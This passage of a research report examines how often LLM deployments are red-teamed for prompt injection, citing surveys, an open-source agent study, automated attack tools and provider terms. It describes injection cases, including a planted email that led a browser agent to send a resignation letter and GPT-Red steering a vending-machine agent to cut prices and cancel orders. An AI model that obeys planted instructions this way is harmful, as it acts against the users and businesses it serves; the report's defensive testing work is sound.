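For the last row, the researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new kinds of attack on both copies. The copy retrained on the larger collection resisted the attacks less well. This happened in three of their four comparisons, which covered two models and two ways of retraining.

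The failure rates are less convincing than they look. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) points out that they represent 19 and 11 failures out of only 40 tasks, which the researchers picked because simple attacks already worked on them. In the other three comparisons, the difference was one or two tasks, which could easily be chance.

The better evidence comes from looking at how the attacks worked. He et al. had a language model describe the trick behind each successful attack, such as telling the agent that it had already finished the user's task. They grouped similar tricks, then measured how well the groups explained a separate set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early. Both programs kept producing successful attacks but seemed to find few new tricks.

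Both programs had features meant to encourage variety, but these rewarded differences in wording. RL-Hammer could pass its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Instead, He and colleagues built a program that earns extra reward for a new trick. It scored about 0.6, but the measure may have favoured their program because they based its reward on the same kind of score.

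There is no standard way to count distinct attacks. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that researchers have no fixed, shared classification of injection techniques for comparing attack tools and defences. If a supplier tells the retailer that it has tested its chatbot against 10,000 successful attacks, the retailer should ask how many different techniques those attacks used. In its own reports, the retailer could list each flaw once, with the patterns that exposed it.

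### Fixing, rerunning and keeping the tests

A programmer can easily check a fix in ordinary code, for example by testing directly that the refund function now rejects any sum above the purchase price. Checking a change to the system prompt takes many more runs.

Suppose an attack succeeded in 3 of 50 runs before a change and in none of 50 afterwards. If the change had no effect, there would still be about a 12% chance of all three successes falling in the first 50 runs. Another 150 runs after the change without a success would reduce that chance to less than 1%. At two cents each, those 150 runs would cost about $3, plus the cost of the chatbot's own usage.

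The retailer should then keep the attack as a regression test, which programmers rerun after each change to check that an old fault hasn't come back. RAMPART is meant for this. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) explains that PyRIT is mainly for security researchers who attack a finished system, while RAMPART is for the engineers who are still building it. These engineers describe an attack in the same format as their other software tests. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Open Sources AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026) reports that each test can return a pass or a fail and run automatically with the others.

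A chatbot's replies vary, so an attack that fails once may work on another try. The retailer might therefore run each saved attack 20 times and count the test as failed if any attempt works. It should repeat the tests whenever someone edits the system prompt, adds a tool or switches to a new version of the model. It also needs to add new attacks from time to time.

Model developers can go much further. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company attacks its own browser agent, which reads websites and emails and acts on a user's behalf. OpenAI trained a language model to write injections and test them in a simulator, which shows how the agent would privately reason and respond. The attacking model then revises the injection and tries again, several times if necessary.

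One attack used a planted email containing instructions for the agent to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office message, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI uses attacks like this to train new versions of the agent and to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

GPT-Red continued this work. OpenAI trained it against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time, so it had to keep finding stronger attacks. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained that model on GPT-Red's attacks, so an attacker using different methods might succeed more often.

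OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a vending machine in its office, which was run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy, then attacked the live machine. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, the lowest price allowed, and to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents. It also made the agent cancel another customer's order.

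## How many deployments are tested against documented attack patterns?

Nobody seems to have counted language-model deployments, let alone recorded which ones have been tested with attacks. When SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, announced Zeltser and Yu's survey, it complained of a related gap. Existing surveys, it said, measure AI adoption, incidents and governance policies, but don't tell a security leader which AI assets other companies are protecting. A count would also require a list of deployments, and few companies have one. When Pentera asked 300 executives whether they knew how many AI systems their companies were using, none claimed full visibility.

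The evidence is partial and comes from a few surveys, one inspection of public code and one index of what the makers of commercial agents disclose. The share that test ranges from 5% to 68%, depending on the source and the question asked.

### What the surveys asked

IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 71% of organisations "haven't tested their AI systems at all". ITPro's *Red teaming comes to the fore as devs tackle AI application flaws* covers a survey by Applause, and BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) covers one by SandboxAQ. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) includes a figure for companies that assess AI tools before using them. Pentera also asked two relevant questions.

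In the table, words in quotation marks are the survey's own, and the rest paraphrases the question or the published finding.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | Question | Result | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IANS | 113 heads of security, first half of 2026 | Has the organisation tested its AI security? | 29% had | IANS, which sells research and advice to security leaders |
| SandboxAQ | More than 100 senior security leaders in the US and EU, 2025 | Has the organisation carried out a full security assessment specific to AI? | 28% had | SandboxAQ, which sells security software |
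| Applause | More than 4,400 respondents, 2025 | Does the organisation use red teaming when it develops AI applications? | 33% did | Applause, which sells software testing |
| Pentera, on penetration tests | 300 executives at large US companies, December 2025 | "During a penetration test, where do you direct the pentesters" | 52% included AI systems | Pentera, which sells automated penetration testing |
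| Pentera, on attack scenarios | The same 300 executives | Which "AI-related threat scenarios" does the company test in its "red teaming or offensive security program"? | 68% included prompt injection or manipulation of the model | Pentera |
| World Economic Forum | 804 executives, officials, academics and others, August to October 2025 | Does the organisation have "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before it deploys them? | 64% did | World Economic Forum |

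Sampling error explains little of the spread. If both samples were random, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 22% to 38% for IANS's 29% and 63% to 73% for Pentera's 68%.

### Why the answers differ so much

Pentera surveyed only companies with at least 3,000 employees. They spend an average of about $300,000 a year on penetration testing, and none spends less than $50,000, so they can add a chatbot to their list of targets fairly easily. But in the British government's survey, only 13% of businesses had carried out any penetration test in the past year. A firm that has never paid anyone to attack its website probably hasn't paid anyone to attack its chatbot, though an employee may have tried it informally. Even IANS's 29% is probably too high for businesses in general, since the organisations in its sample all have a head of security.

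The size of the companies may not fully explain Pentera's 68%. Executives picked attack scenarios from a list, and only 4% chose the option for companies that had added no AI-related scenarios. That implies about 96% test something related to AI, yet only 52% said they direct penetration testers at AI systems. Some companies may use their own staff to test for prompt injection and send outside testers elsewhere. But the list also mixed attacks on AI with attacks that use it. The most common answer, at 72%, was AI-generated phishing and impersonation, which mainly targets people. Executives answering an eight-minute questionnaire also may not have checked whether anyone had tried prompt injection on a particular chatbot.

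Another answer in the same survey suggests that the 68% may be too high. Only 1% of executives chose the option saying they were very confident about defending their AI and that their company was "well-prepared and tested". The two answers don't contradict each other, because testing can lower confidence by exposing flaws. Still, if two-thirds of these companies regularly attacked their AI systems and fixed what they found, more than three or four of the 300 executives would probably have chosen that option.

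A respondent's job can also affect the answer. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) compares security leaders' and practitioners' answers to an identically worded question. Half of the leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, against 36% of the practitioners. Only 57 leaders took part, and they didn't necessarily work at the same organisations as the practitioners, so chance could explain some of the difference. If leaders tend to overestimate what their organisations do, Pentera's and IANS's figures are probably too high, because both surveys questioned leaders.

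All the figures in the table count organisations, and one organisation can have many deployments. Suppose the retailer has a support chatbot, a search tool for staff, a program that drafts product descriptions and another that sorts complaints. If it has attacked only the support chatbot, it can truthfully say that it tests its AI for prompt injection, even though it has tested only one deployment in four. If 100 companies had ten deployments each and 68 of them tested one, the survey result would be 68%, but only 6.8% of the deployments would have been tested. A sensible company would start with its riskiest system, so the untested ones may matter less, but we can't tell from a count of organisations whether companies do this.

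The Forum's question is looser than the others because a company can assess a tool without attacking it. The retailer could read the supplier's security certificates, send a questionnaire or check where the supplier stores customer data, and then answer yes. The question also covers tools that a company buys for its own staff, such as a writing assistant.

According to the World Economic Forum, the share of organisations with such a process rose from 37% to 64% in a year. The rise is far too large to be chance, but the two samples were different. The Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) used answers from 321 people, after screening 409 participants from 57 countries. According to its methodology, the next survey used answers from 804 people, after screening 873 participants from 99 countries. More organisations probably assess their AI tools now, but some of the rise may come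 from the change in who answered.

The Forum's survey is the only one in the table that measured whether organisations repeat their assessments. It found that 40% review their AI tools periodically and 24% assess them once. So more than a third of organisations with an assessment process check a tool only once, and would miss any flaw that a later change introduced.

The similarity between SandboxAQ's 28% and IANS's 29% may be a coincidence. SandboxAQ's figure is for a "full" assessment, which would exclude a company that had tried a few attacks on one chatbot but could include one that had reviewed all its AI suppliers' documents without trying any attacks.

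Applause's 33% is more relevant because it covers red teaming by organisations that develop AI applications, and 55% of the developers named chatbots and customer support tools as their main focus. However, the survey also asked about customers' experiences with AI, so presumably far fewer than 4,400 people answered the question about red teaming. Applause recommends red teaming partly to find bias and inaccurate answers, so a company that hires people to look for offensive replies could be part of the 33% even if nobody has tried to trick its chatbot into giving a refund.

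Companies that sell testing produced three of the six results, and their commercial interest could bias the figures in either direction. They could use a low figure to argue that customers are exposed, or a high one to argue that any company that doesn't test is falling behind. Applause found that a third of organisations use red teaming, and its researchers called for more of it. Pentera found that two-thirds test for prompt injection, and it presents AI security testing as already under way. Readers therefore can't correct for the bias by adjusting all the figures in one direction.

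### Red teaming with AI

The larger figure in the SANS survey that Bromiley wrote up, 61%, is the share of practitioners who use AI in their red-team work, up from 33% in 2025. They use AI to carry out attacks or to help plan and report them, and the target may be an ordinary company network rather than an AI deployment.

Practitioners in the survey said the main benefits were help turning findings into a list of fixes (61%) and more realistic simulations of threats (52%). Their top worry, also at 52%, was that automated attacks might damage live systems.

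The figure is easy to misread. A SANS Institute press release introduces it with "Red teaming moved from minority to majority practice in a single year", but the rest of the sentence is about practitioners using AI in red teaming. Someone who remembers only the opening words could conclude that most organisations now red-team their AI. The SANS and Applause figures for 2025 are both 33%, so someone could also combine the two surveys and wrongly conclude that red teaming of AI applications had nearly doubled.

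The survey covered 536 practitioners and had 14 sponsors, including XBOW, which sells penetration testing carried out by AI. It is reasonable evidence that security teams have adopted AI as a tool.

### What 157 open-source agents contain

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, inspected code instead of surveying people. They searched GitHub, a code-sharing website, for agents with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. Their searches in May 2026 returned 5,852 results, including duplicates. They kept projects that used a language model, included something users could run or install, and let the model take at least one kind of action, such as editing files or controlling a web browser.

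This left 157 projects, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Nearly half (46%) were coding assistants or agents that automate software development. Another 20% were personal assistants, and 12% controlled a browser or computer.

Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests. They recorded where the agent could act, what limited its actions, what tests the project contained, and how untrusted text or a leaked password might lead to harm. Automated searches and a language model helped find relevant files, which people then checked. Reviewers had to cite something in the project to support every label.

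The table combines the counts of tests and safeguards from Dai and colleagues, who give the safeguard counts separately for each kind of risk. The safeguard counts in the table are therefore minimums.

| What the project contained | Projects | Share of 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or authorisation controls | At least 143 | 91% |
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Sandboxing or isolation | At least 107 | 68% |
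| Permission or policy controls | At least 102 | 65% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or tests resembling red teaming | 78 | 49.7% |
| Prompt-injection, adversarial, jailbreak or red-team tests | 8 | 5.1% |

This study is the only evidence in this report that compares safeguards with adversarial tests in the same set of products. At least 143 projects had some way to approve or authorise actions, but only eight had tests with prompt injection or similar attacks. The safeguards in the table are mostly permission limits, so the study can't show whether filters and system prompts are equally common.

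The 157 projects were selected from popular ones. Treating them as a random sample of similar agents would give a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 10% for the 5.1% figure, but this shows only how much chance might matter. The definition of an adversarial test is a larger source of uncertainty.

The conventional tests check, for example, whether a file operation returns the right result. The security tests for Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, include checks that the agent can't visit forbidden websites and that the software removes password fields before the model sees a page. These tests don't involve an attacker who tries to persuade the model, but they check limits that would reduce the damage if one succeeded. They also relate to documented attack patterns, since OWASP lists sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency alongside prompt injection. The share of projects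 with a test for at least one documented pattern is therefore probably well above 5.1%.

The group of 78 is very mixed. Some projects only measure how well an agent completes its tasks, while Cordum has red-team scenarios that test its approval rules and the separation between customers' data. A stricter or looser reading of "red teaming" could move several projects between this group and the group of eight. The boundary is uncertain because Dai and colleagues developed their categories as they went along and didn't measure how often reviewers agreed.

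Some of the eight may also fall short of systematic red teaming. One of them, oh-my-claudecode, checks that its software keeps the system instructions at the start of a prompt and rejects suspicious file names. These checks are useful, but they test ordinary code and don't involve attacking a running model. A test file also doesn't show how often anyone runs it or whether they rerun it after a change.

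The researchers identified 45 projects in which untrusted text, such as a web page or a tool's output, could influence a later action. Of these, 44 (97.8%) had no prompt-injection or adversarial tests. The projects with the clearest need for such tests were no more likely to have them than the others, although the numbers are too small to compare properly. The count of 45 seems low, since 119 projects had some kind of browser access and could presumably read text written by strangers.

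Some projects also lacked safeguards. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on the host computer, 45 had no sandbox. Dai and colleagues recommend that each risky action have a test that fails if someone removes its safeguard, such as the retailer's limit on refunds.

### What public code can't show

Deployers may keep their tests private. A company might hire testers, receive a confidential report and fix the flaws without putting any attacks in its public code. It might also hide its attack list so that real attackers can't study it. OpenAI trains models to attack its own agents, so it could have tested Codex extensively without the tests appearing on GitHub.

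This probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Of these projects, 87.3% published conventional tests and 60.5% published security or safety tests. If their programmers routinely saved successful prompt injections as regression tests, many would presumably keep them with the other tests. The study is therefore better evidence that programmers rarely include adversarial tests in their everyday work than that nobody ever attacks these agents.

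The sample is weaker evidence about companies. Popular public projects may have more tests than a typical internal chatbot because outsiders can read the code and complain about it. But a bank may have a security team, auditors and a budget that most open-source projects lack. The sample also contains many coding agents, and few of the projects are likely to resemble a customer support chatbot. It also doesn't show what happens after someone installs an agent and connects it to their own documents, accounts and tools, which is the configuration a deployer needs to test.

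### What the makers of commercial agents publish

Most makers of well-known commercial agents publish little about their testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Twelve were mainly chat products, five operated a browser, phone or computer, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build and run their own agents.

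The researchers recorded 45 fields of information about each agent but did not attack the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the results, but only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

| What the researchers found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A bug bounty or a process for reporting flaws | 18 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
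| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |

A system card is a developer's account of how it evaluated a system and what it found. The four agents with their own cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that train their own models. The three with documented outside testing were Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the 30 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and only the four with system cards disclosed safety evaluations of the agent at work.

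The researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents. Three others have documented tests, and the remaining four may have disclosed something incomplete. HubSpot, for instance, reports that PacketLabs carried out a penetration test of its Breeze agents, but gives no method or results. A customer can't tell whether the testers tried prompt injection or only looked for ordinary flaws in the website.

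Developers may have tested agents without publishing the results. Microsoft's red team may well have tested Copilot Studio, which has no system card of its own. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing for Perplexity's Comet browser, but Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection. Outside researchers also attacked Comet in 2025 and found several prompt-injection vulnerabilities, including one that let a web page give it commands. The Index therefore shows how little a customer can learn before choosing an agent, but its figures are not the share of agents that anyone has tested.

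Deployers most need safety information about business platforms, but that is where it is scarcest. The researchers found nothing for 66% of the safety fields across the 13 business platforms, compared with 44% for chat products. For seven of the platforms, they found descriptions of optional guardrails but none of sandboxing or containment. If the retailer builds its support agent on one of these platforms, it has to decide which guardrails to switch on, often without any published results showing how well they work.

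Even an excellent report from the platform's maker would cover only part of the retailer's system. Staufer and colleagues point out that neither the maker nor the business that uses the platform fully controls or sees what the other contributes. Each might reasonably assume the other has done the testing.

### The best estimate, and how to improve it

Many large companies report having tested at least one AI system, but nobody has measured the share of deployments that are tested systematically against documented attacks. That share is probably well under half. If Pentera's 68% is accurate and those companies test half of their AI systems for prompt injection, about a third of deployments at large companies would have had such a test. Fewer would have had one that followed a written attack list and was repeated after changes. The share at smaller companies is probably lower still. The half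 is a guess, and companies with the most deployments might test more than half of theirs.

Of the popular open-source agent projects, 5.1% had public adversarial tests. That figure shouldn't replace the estimate above, because many companies' tests would never appear in such a count.

A better survey would randomly sample deployments rather than organisations and ask for the most recent test record for each one. The record should show which attack patterns the testers used, how many times they ran each, which attacks succeeded and when the test took place. Respondents could remove the details of any unfixed flaw. Asking for a document would also make it harder for an executive to answer yes based on hearsay.

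If about 10% of deployments had such a record, a random sample of roughly 400 would be enough to estimate the share to within three percentage points, 95% of the time. Deployments at the same company tend to resemble each other, so a survey that took several from each company would need a larger sample.

Finding a list to draw the sample from is harder, but partial lists exist. The study of chatbot plugins identified 10,417 websites, and researchers could choose 400 of them and contact the owners. For larger companies, cloud security firms such as Orca Security already scan the live systems of more than 1,200 organisations. A scan can find an agent and show whether it has a guardrail, but it normally can't show whether anyone has tested the agent by attacking it, so the firm would still have to ask for the test record.

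The British government could get a rougher answer sooner by adding questions to its annual survey. About 440 businesses in the latest edition had adopted AI, though many of them probably have no product to test. The government could first ask whether a business has built AI into a product or internal tool. It could then ask those that have, "In the past 12 months, has anyone used a written list of attacks to try to make the system break your rules?" It could also ask those that answer yes whether they have repeated the attacks since they last changed the system.

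## What inside organisations keeps adversarial testing from becoming routine?

Security executives mostly blame a lack of skills and poor knowledge of where their company uses AI. Surveys also show that responsibility for AI security is often unclear, which may matter just as much. Less evidence supports the other common explanations: that companies are in too much of a hurry, that filters are easier to buy than tests, and that deployers trust the model developer to have done the testing.

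Nearly all of this evidence comes from asking people what keeps them from testing routinely. Nobody seems to have compared deployers that test with similar deployers that don't, so a common answer may not be a real cause.

### Skills and budget

Pentera asked the 300 executives it surveyed to choose their two biggest barriers to securing AI. The right-hand column gives an example of how each barrier could stop the retailer from testing its chatbot.

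| Barrier | Share who chose it | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of internal expertise | 50% | Nobody knows how to write a prompt injection |
| Limited visibility of AI use | 48% | The security team hasn't heard about marketing's new chatbot |
| Lack of dedicated tools | 36% | Staff would have to type in every attack by hand |
| Unclear testing methods | 30% | Nobody can say how many attacks are enough |
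| Limited budget | 17% | The finance director won't pay for a test |

The question was about securing AI in general, so someone who chose "lack of internal expertise" may have been thinking about setting up a filter. Lack of expertise also doesn't always prevent testing. Since 68% of the same executives said their company tests for prompt injection, at least 18% must have reported both testing and a lack of expertise.

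Other surveys do support the skills explanation. In Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), the most common challenge was a shortage of talent, named by 39% of 183 respondents, up from about 25% a year earlier. Lakera recruited some respondents through Gandalf, its online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. These players presumably know more about prompt injection than most people, so the shortage could be worse elsewhere. Respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey also cited skills gaps. But Lakera sells filters and Pentera sells automated tests, and both products appeal to companies that lack skilled staff.

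To test its chatbot, the retailer needs to know its own refund policy, how prompt injection works and how to program a test. It may employ people with each kind of knowledge, but probably nobody with all three. Still, a first test doesn't require a specialist. Microsoft's red team found that simple handwritten tricks often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and the returns staff could write some of the simple ones. Some companies that blame a lack of expertise may just not feel confident enough to start. Expertise matters more for finding flaws in the software around the model, such as a conversation history that visitors can forge.

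Budget came a distant fifth, partly because each executive could choose only two barriers. It could have been the third choice of everyone who didn't pick it. The companies are also large, spending an average of $2.48 million a year on cyber security, not counting salaries. All but one of the 300 executives expected AI to increase their spending in 2026.

Most of the cost of red teaming is staff time, however, and 64% of the executives expected to spend more without hiring anyone. These companies seem to have more money for products than for people. If so, "lack of internal expertise" is partly a budget problem, since a company could pay a specialist. The nine working days that a first test might take would also come out of the product team's schedule, so a security executive might never count them against the security budget.

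Executives may also avoid answers that reflect badly on them. Those who help set the budget may rather blame a shortage of specialists, which is nobody's fault, than a budget they are partly responsible for. They may also be reluctant to admit that AI security isn't their top priority. No more than 12% told Pentera this, but when it asked which three parts of their systems worried them most, at most a fifth included AI, while about half chose cloud infrastructure.

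So AI is probably a lower priority than the executives' list of barriers suggests. This may be reasonable when security staff have little spare time, because among companies that reported a break-in, more than 60% said it affected web-facing systems, compared with 18% for AI systems.

The SANS survey gives another reason to be careful with leaders' answers. Half of the leaders reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, but 44% said their organisation was still in the early stages of writing its AI policy. Bromiley notes that some leaders gave both answers.

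Budget probably matters more at small firms, which Pentera didn't survey. Some website owners in the chatbot plugin study had let their OpenAI quota run out, and they are unlikely to pay for a penetration test.

### Hidden systems and unclear methods

A company can't test a chatbot it doesn't know about. Larger companies seem to keep better track of their AI, although many still struggle. Pentera found that 78% of executives at companies with 3,000 to 4,999 employees had limited visibility of AI use, compared with 57% at companies with 10,000 or more.

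This is a good explanation for why systems that staff set up on their own, such as a marketing team's chatbot, go untested, but it can't explain why a retailer hasn't tested the support chatbot on its home page.

Unclear methods could delay testing even when everyone knows about the system. Public catalogues describe the attacks but don't specify how much testing is enough for the retailer. If an attack fails in all 50 attempts, its true success rate could still be about 6%. The retailer might accept that risk if the attack yields a £40 refund but not if it reveals a stranger's address, and it has to decide that itself. A manager who wants a simple pass or fail may find this frustrating.

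A shortage of testing tools is a less convincing explanation, because PyRIT, Garak and Promptfoo are free. Pentera discusses the 36% who lacked dedicated tools mainly in terms of finding, monitoring and securing AI systems, so many of them probably wanted defensive products.

Some companies may be waiting for better tools. Jake Williams, a faculty member at IANS, thinks the right tool in 18 months probably won't resemble anything on sale today. That is a good reason to avoid a three-year contract for a testing product, but companies needn't wait to write down what their chatbots must never do, because they can use that list with any tool.

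### A chatbot that falls between two teams

Suppose a product team builds the retailer's chatbot. It writes the system prompt, connects the refund tool and sends a few dozen messages to check that the replies are polite and accurate. The team knows the refund policy, but nobody on it has heard of indirect prompt injection.

The retailer's security team pays for a penetration test of the website every April and gives the testers a list of targets, such as the login page, the payment system and the servers. The testers' only check on the chat box is that it doesn't run code that visitors type into it. They know how to attack software, but they wouldn't recognise a wrong answer about refunds because they don't know that the retailer stops giving them after thirty days.

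Product and security teams can each assume that the other has tested a company's chatbot. The product team may think the penetration test covers everything on the website, while the security team may consider a wrong answer about refunds a quality problem. The product team may also rewrite the system prompt when the next penetration test is 11 months away.

Several surveys suggest this kind of confusion is common. In Yu and Zeltser's survey, the security chief or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared accountability and none had the main responsibility. Another one in eight said their organisation hadn't decided who was accountable.

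Pentera found that several teams shared responsibility at 56% of companies, while the security team alone was responsible at 20%. Only 1% of the executives said nobody was responsible. Teams can share the work successfully if one person is in charge, but Pentera didn't ask whether anyone was, so the 56% doesn't show how many companies have a problem.

A survey by the security company Acuvity gave a different ranking. Security Magazine reports that chief information officers led AI security at 29% of organisations, chief data officers at 17% and infrastructure teams at 15%. Security chiefs came fourth, at 14.5%. Yu and Zeltser surveyed security professionals, who may be more likely to name their own boss. The three surveys differ on who is usually in charge, but in all three the security chief or security team has sole or primary responsibility at only a minority of organisations.

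Zeltser also gives one of the few figures linking a suspected cause to a result. Respondents whose organisations hadn't settled who was accountable were about twice as likely to have no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose security chief was accountable. This is weak evidence about testing, because the question was about controls and the first group was small, at roughly 38 people if one in eight of 300 gave that answer. A company that has only just started using AI might also lack both an owner and controls without one causing the other.

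Naming an owner doesn't give that person time to do the work, either. Security teams seem to be getting responsibility for AI faster than the means to act on it. Bromiley found that 76% of security teams had a role in governing their organisation's AI, up from 68% the year before, but the share with a formal risk programme barely changed.

Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) recommends choosing the three riskiest uses of AI, enforcing policies for them with technical controls, and giving each one an owner. This would help the retailer, whose refund chatbot would surely be one of the three. But the chatbot's owner could follow all of this advice without ever attacking the chatbot to test the controls.

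### Too busy deploying to test

Plenty of evidence shows that companies adopt AI faster than they secure it. According to BetaNews, 79% of the organisations in SandboxAQ's survey used AI in production, but only 28% had carried out a full AI-specific security assessment. At least 51% were therefore using AI in production without such an assessment.

*The GenAI Application Security Report* describes a similar gap, based on a survey of 250 engineering and security staff that Pynt, a security company, commissioned in September 2025. Three-quarters of their organisations used language models in applications for customers, but only 54% had fully deployed security for the models. At least 21% therefore had customers using a model before they had finished securing it. "Security" could include filters, access controls or anything else the respondents had in mind, so the survey doesn't show how many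 had tested their models.

People in the industry often say that organisations are adopting AI faster than they can secure it. One IT manager told Lakera, "Our adoption has been faster than our ability to build safeguards." In a survey by Cobalt, which sells penetration testing, more than a third of security staff said that generative AI was moving faster than their teams could manage. ITPro's *Cyber professionals call for a 'strategic pause' on AI adoption* reports that 48% wanted a pause to prepare defences against threats that use generative AI. Those threats could include better phishing emails, not only attacks on their own chatbots.

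These figures show a gap between adoption and testing, but not that speed caused it. Saying that companies adopted AI faster than they tested it is almost the same as saying that they have untested AI. To show that speed is the cause, a survey would have to find that companies that adopt AI quickly test it less than similar companies that adopt it slowly.

Pentera's results suggest that companies can use a lot of AI and still keep track of it. In its sample, 31% of the largest companies had deployed AI across the whole business, compared with 12% of the smallest, and the largest also had better visibility of their AI. The largest companies have more staff and money, so this doesn't prove that fast adoption is harmless.

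Speed could still matter because of the incentives of whoever launches the product. Suppose the retailer's chatbot is ready on 1 November and the product manager wants it live before Christmas. A nine-day test will finish in mid-November. The manager loses nearly two weeks even if the test finds nothing, and more if a programmer has to fix a flaw. The benefit is preventing an attack, for which the manager will get no credit.

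Pynt describes security reviews as the new bottleneck for releases, even "gating them entirely". Its summary page gives no figure for this, and the claim is hard to reconcile with its other conclusion, that companies deploy first and secure later. Perhaps reviews delay some products, while companies release others without review.

Adversarial testing also creates work for people who already have too much. Aikido (2026), which sells security tools to software developers, reports that engineers spend 15% of their time sorting through alerts, or about six hours of a 40-hour week. Two-thirds of respondents had bypassed security, dismissed findings or delayed fixes after dealing with false alarms. Those alerts came from ordinary security tools. A red-team finding is easier to verify because the tester can show what went wrong, such as a refund that a chatbot wrongly issued. But a team that already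 leaves many flaws unfixed has little reason to look for more.

The retailer could avoid some of the delay by launching the chatbot on 1 November to answer questions about deliveries, then switching on the refund tool after the test.

### Why a filter is easier to buy

A filter takes much less work for the retailer. An employee can switch one on in an afternoon, and it keeps running without anyone's attention. It also produces evidence that looks good in a report and is easy for an auditor to check off, such as a screenshot of the settings or a count of the messages it blocked last month.

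A red-team report is harder to show to others than a filter because it lists the retailer's own flaws, and it goes out of date when the product changes. If the retailer doesn't fix a serious flaw, the report proves that somebody knew about it. Unless a customer or an insurer asks for a test, a manager who wants to demonstrate progress has good reasons to choose the filter.

Suppliers make the filter easier still. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* starts with the company's free moderation filter, which a developer can call with a few lines of code. Its second recommendation is adversarial testing, which developers have to do themselves. Cloud providers also build filters into their services, so existing customers may not need to sign a new contract.

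Organisations can also have a legal reason to leave a filter on. Under its *Service Terms*, OpenAI protects API customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. A customer can lose this protection if it "disabled, ignored, or did not use" a relevant filter or safety feature that OpenAI provides. The protection wouldn't help the retailer recover an undeserved refund, which isn't an intellectual property claim, but it gives the retailer's lawyers a specific reason to ask whether the filter is on.

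IANS's figures fit the idea that companies prefer measures they can show. IANS found that 66% of organisations had a dedicated AI policy and 71% hadn't tested their AI systems, so at least 37% had a policy but hadn't tested. However, a policy is a sensible first step, and some of these organisations may have been planning to test later.

In Orca Security's data, more than half of the organisations using Bedrock hadn't configured its filters, so convenience isn't enough to get filters adopted. Some may have used a different filter, but others probably had nobody whose job it was to configure one. Unclear ownership can therefore explain missing filters as well as missing tests. The convenience of filters explains only why a company that has decided to act might start with them.

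Nobody seems to have surveyed buyers about why they chose a filter over a test. The incentives are real, so it is plausible that they affect testing, but this is still a guess.

### The belief that the model developer has done the testing

A deployer might reason that OpenAI or Anthropic has far better testers than it could hire, and that those testers have already spent months attacking the model. This is true, and choosing a well-trained model helps, as the plugin study showed.

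But the developer tested only the model, and the retailer's product also includes the functions the model can call. Suppose two retailers buy the same model. One retailer's refund function rejects any sum above the purchase price, and the other's accepts any amount. A customer who persuades both chatbots to refund £400 for a £40 kettle gets nothing from the first and £400 from the second. The model behaved identically in both cases, so no test of the model alone could have distinguished the two products.

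Data can matter as much as permissions. In the plugin study, a planted comment was far more likely to mislead Claude Sonnet 4 when the software put the web page in the system prompt, and Anthropic couldn't have known which websites would do that. IANS reports that 74% of AI environments already take in data from external connectors, any of which could bring in text the model developer never saw.

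The contracts are fairly clear that the customer has to check the product. OpenAI's standard business agreement from May 2025 makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating whether the output is accurate and appropriate for its purpose. The customer also has to cover OpenAI's costs if someone brings a claim related to the customer's application. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build follow the policy, including when those agents act through tools.

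No one knows how many deployers wrongly rely on the developer's tests. Many businesses in the British government's survey worried little about security when they bought from established companies, but the question covered all software, not just AI. Cobalt's researchers argue that companies without enough expertise rely too heavily on model providers and tool vendors, according to ITPro. But their argument is about who fixes flaws, and Cobalt would benefit if more companies paid for tests. The mistake is easy to make, and some deployers surely make it, but the only evidence that it prevents testing is testimony.

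### Do the terms of use forbid it?

A cautious lawyer could also stop a test over a provider's terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, ban both "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* is stricter and requires approval for any red teaming. OpenRouter resells access to many companies' models, and most of those companies' terms don't support red teaming.

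| Company | What it restricts | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unsolicited safety testing and getting around its safeguards | It recommends red teaming your own application, including with prompt injections |
| Anthropic | Bypassing its guardrails without permission, for example by using jailbreaks or prompt injection to get harmful outputs | Security testing of systems that you own or operate |
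| OpenRouter | All red teaming without approval, including prompt injection | Red teaming that it has approved, which generally takes five business days |

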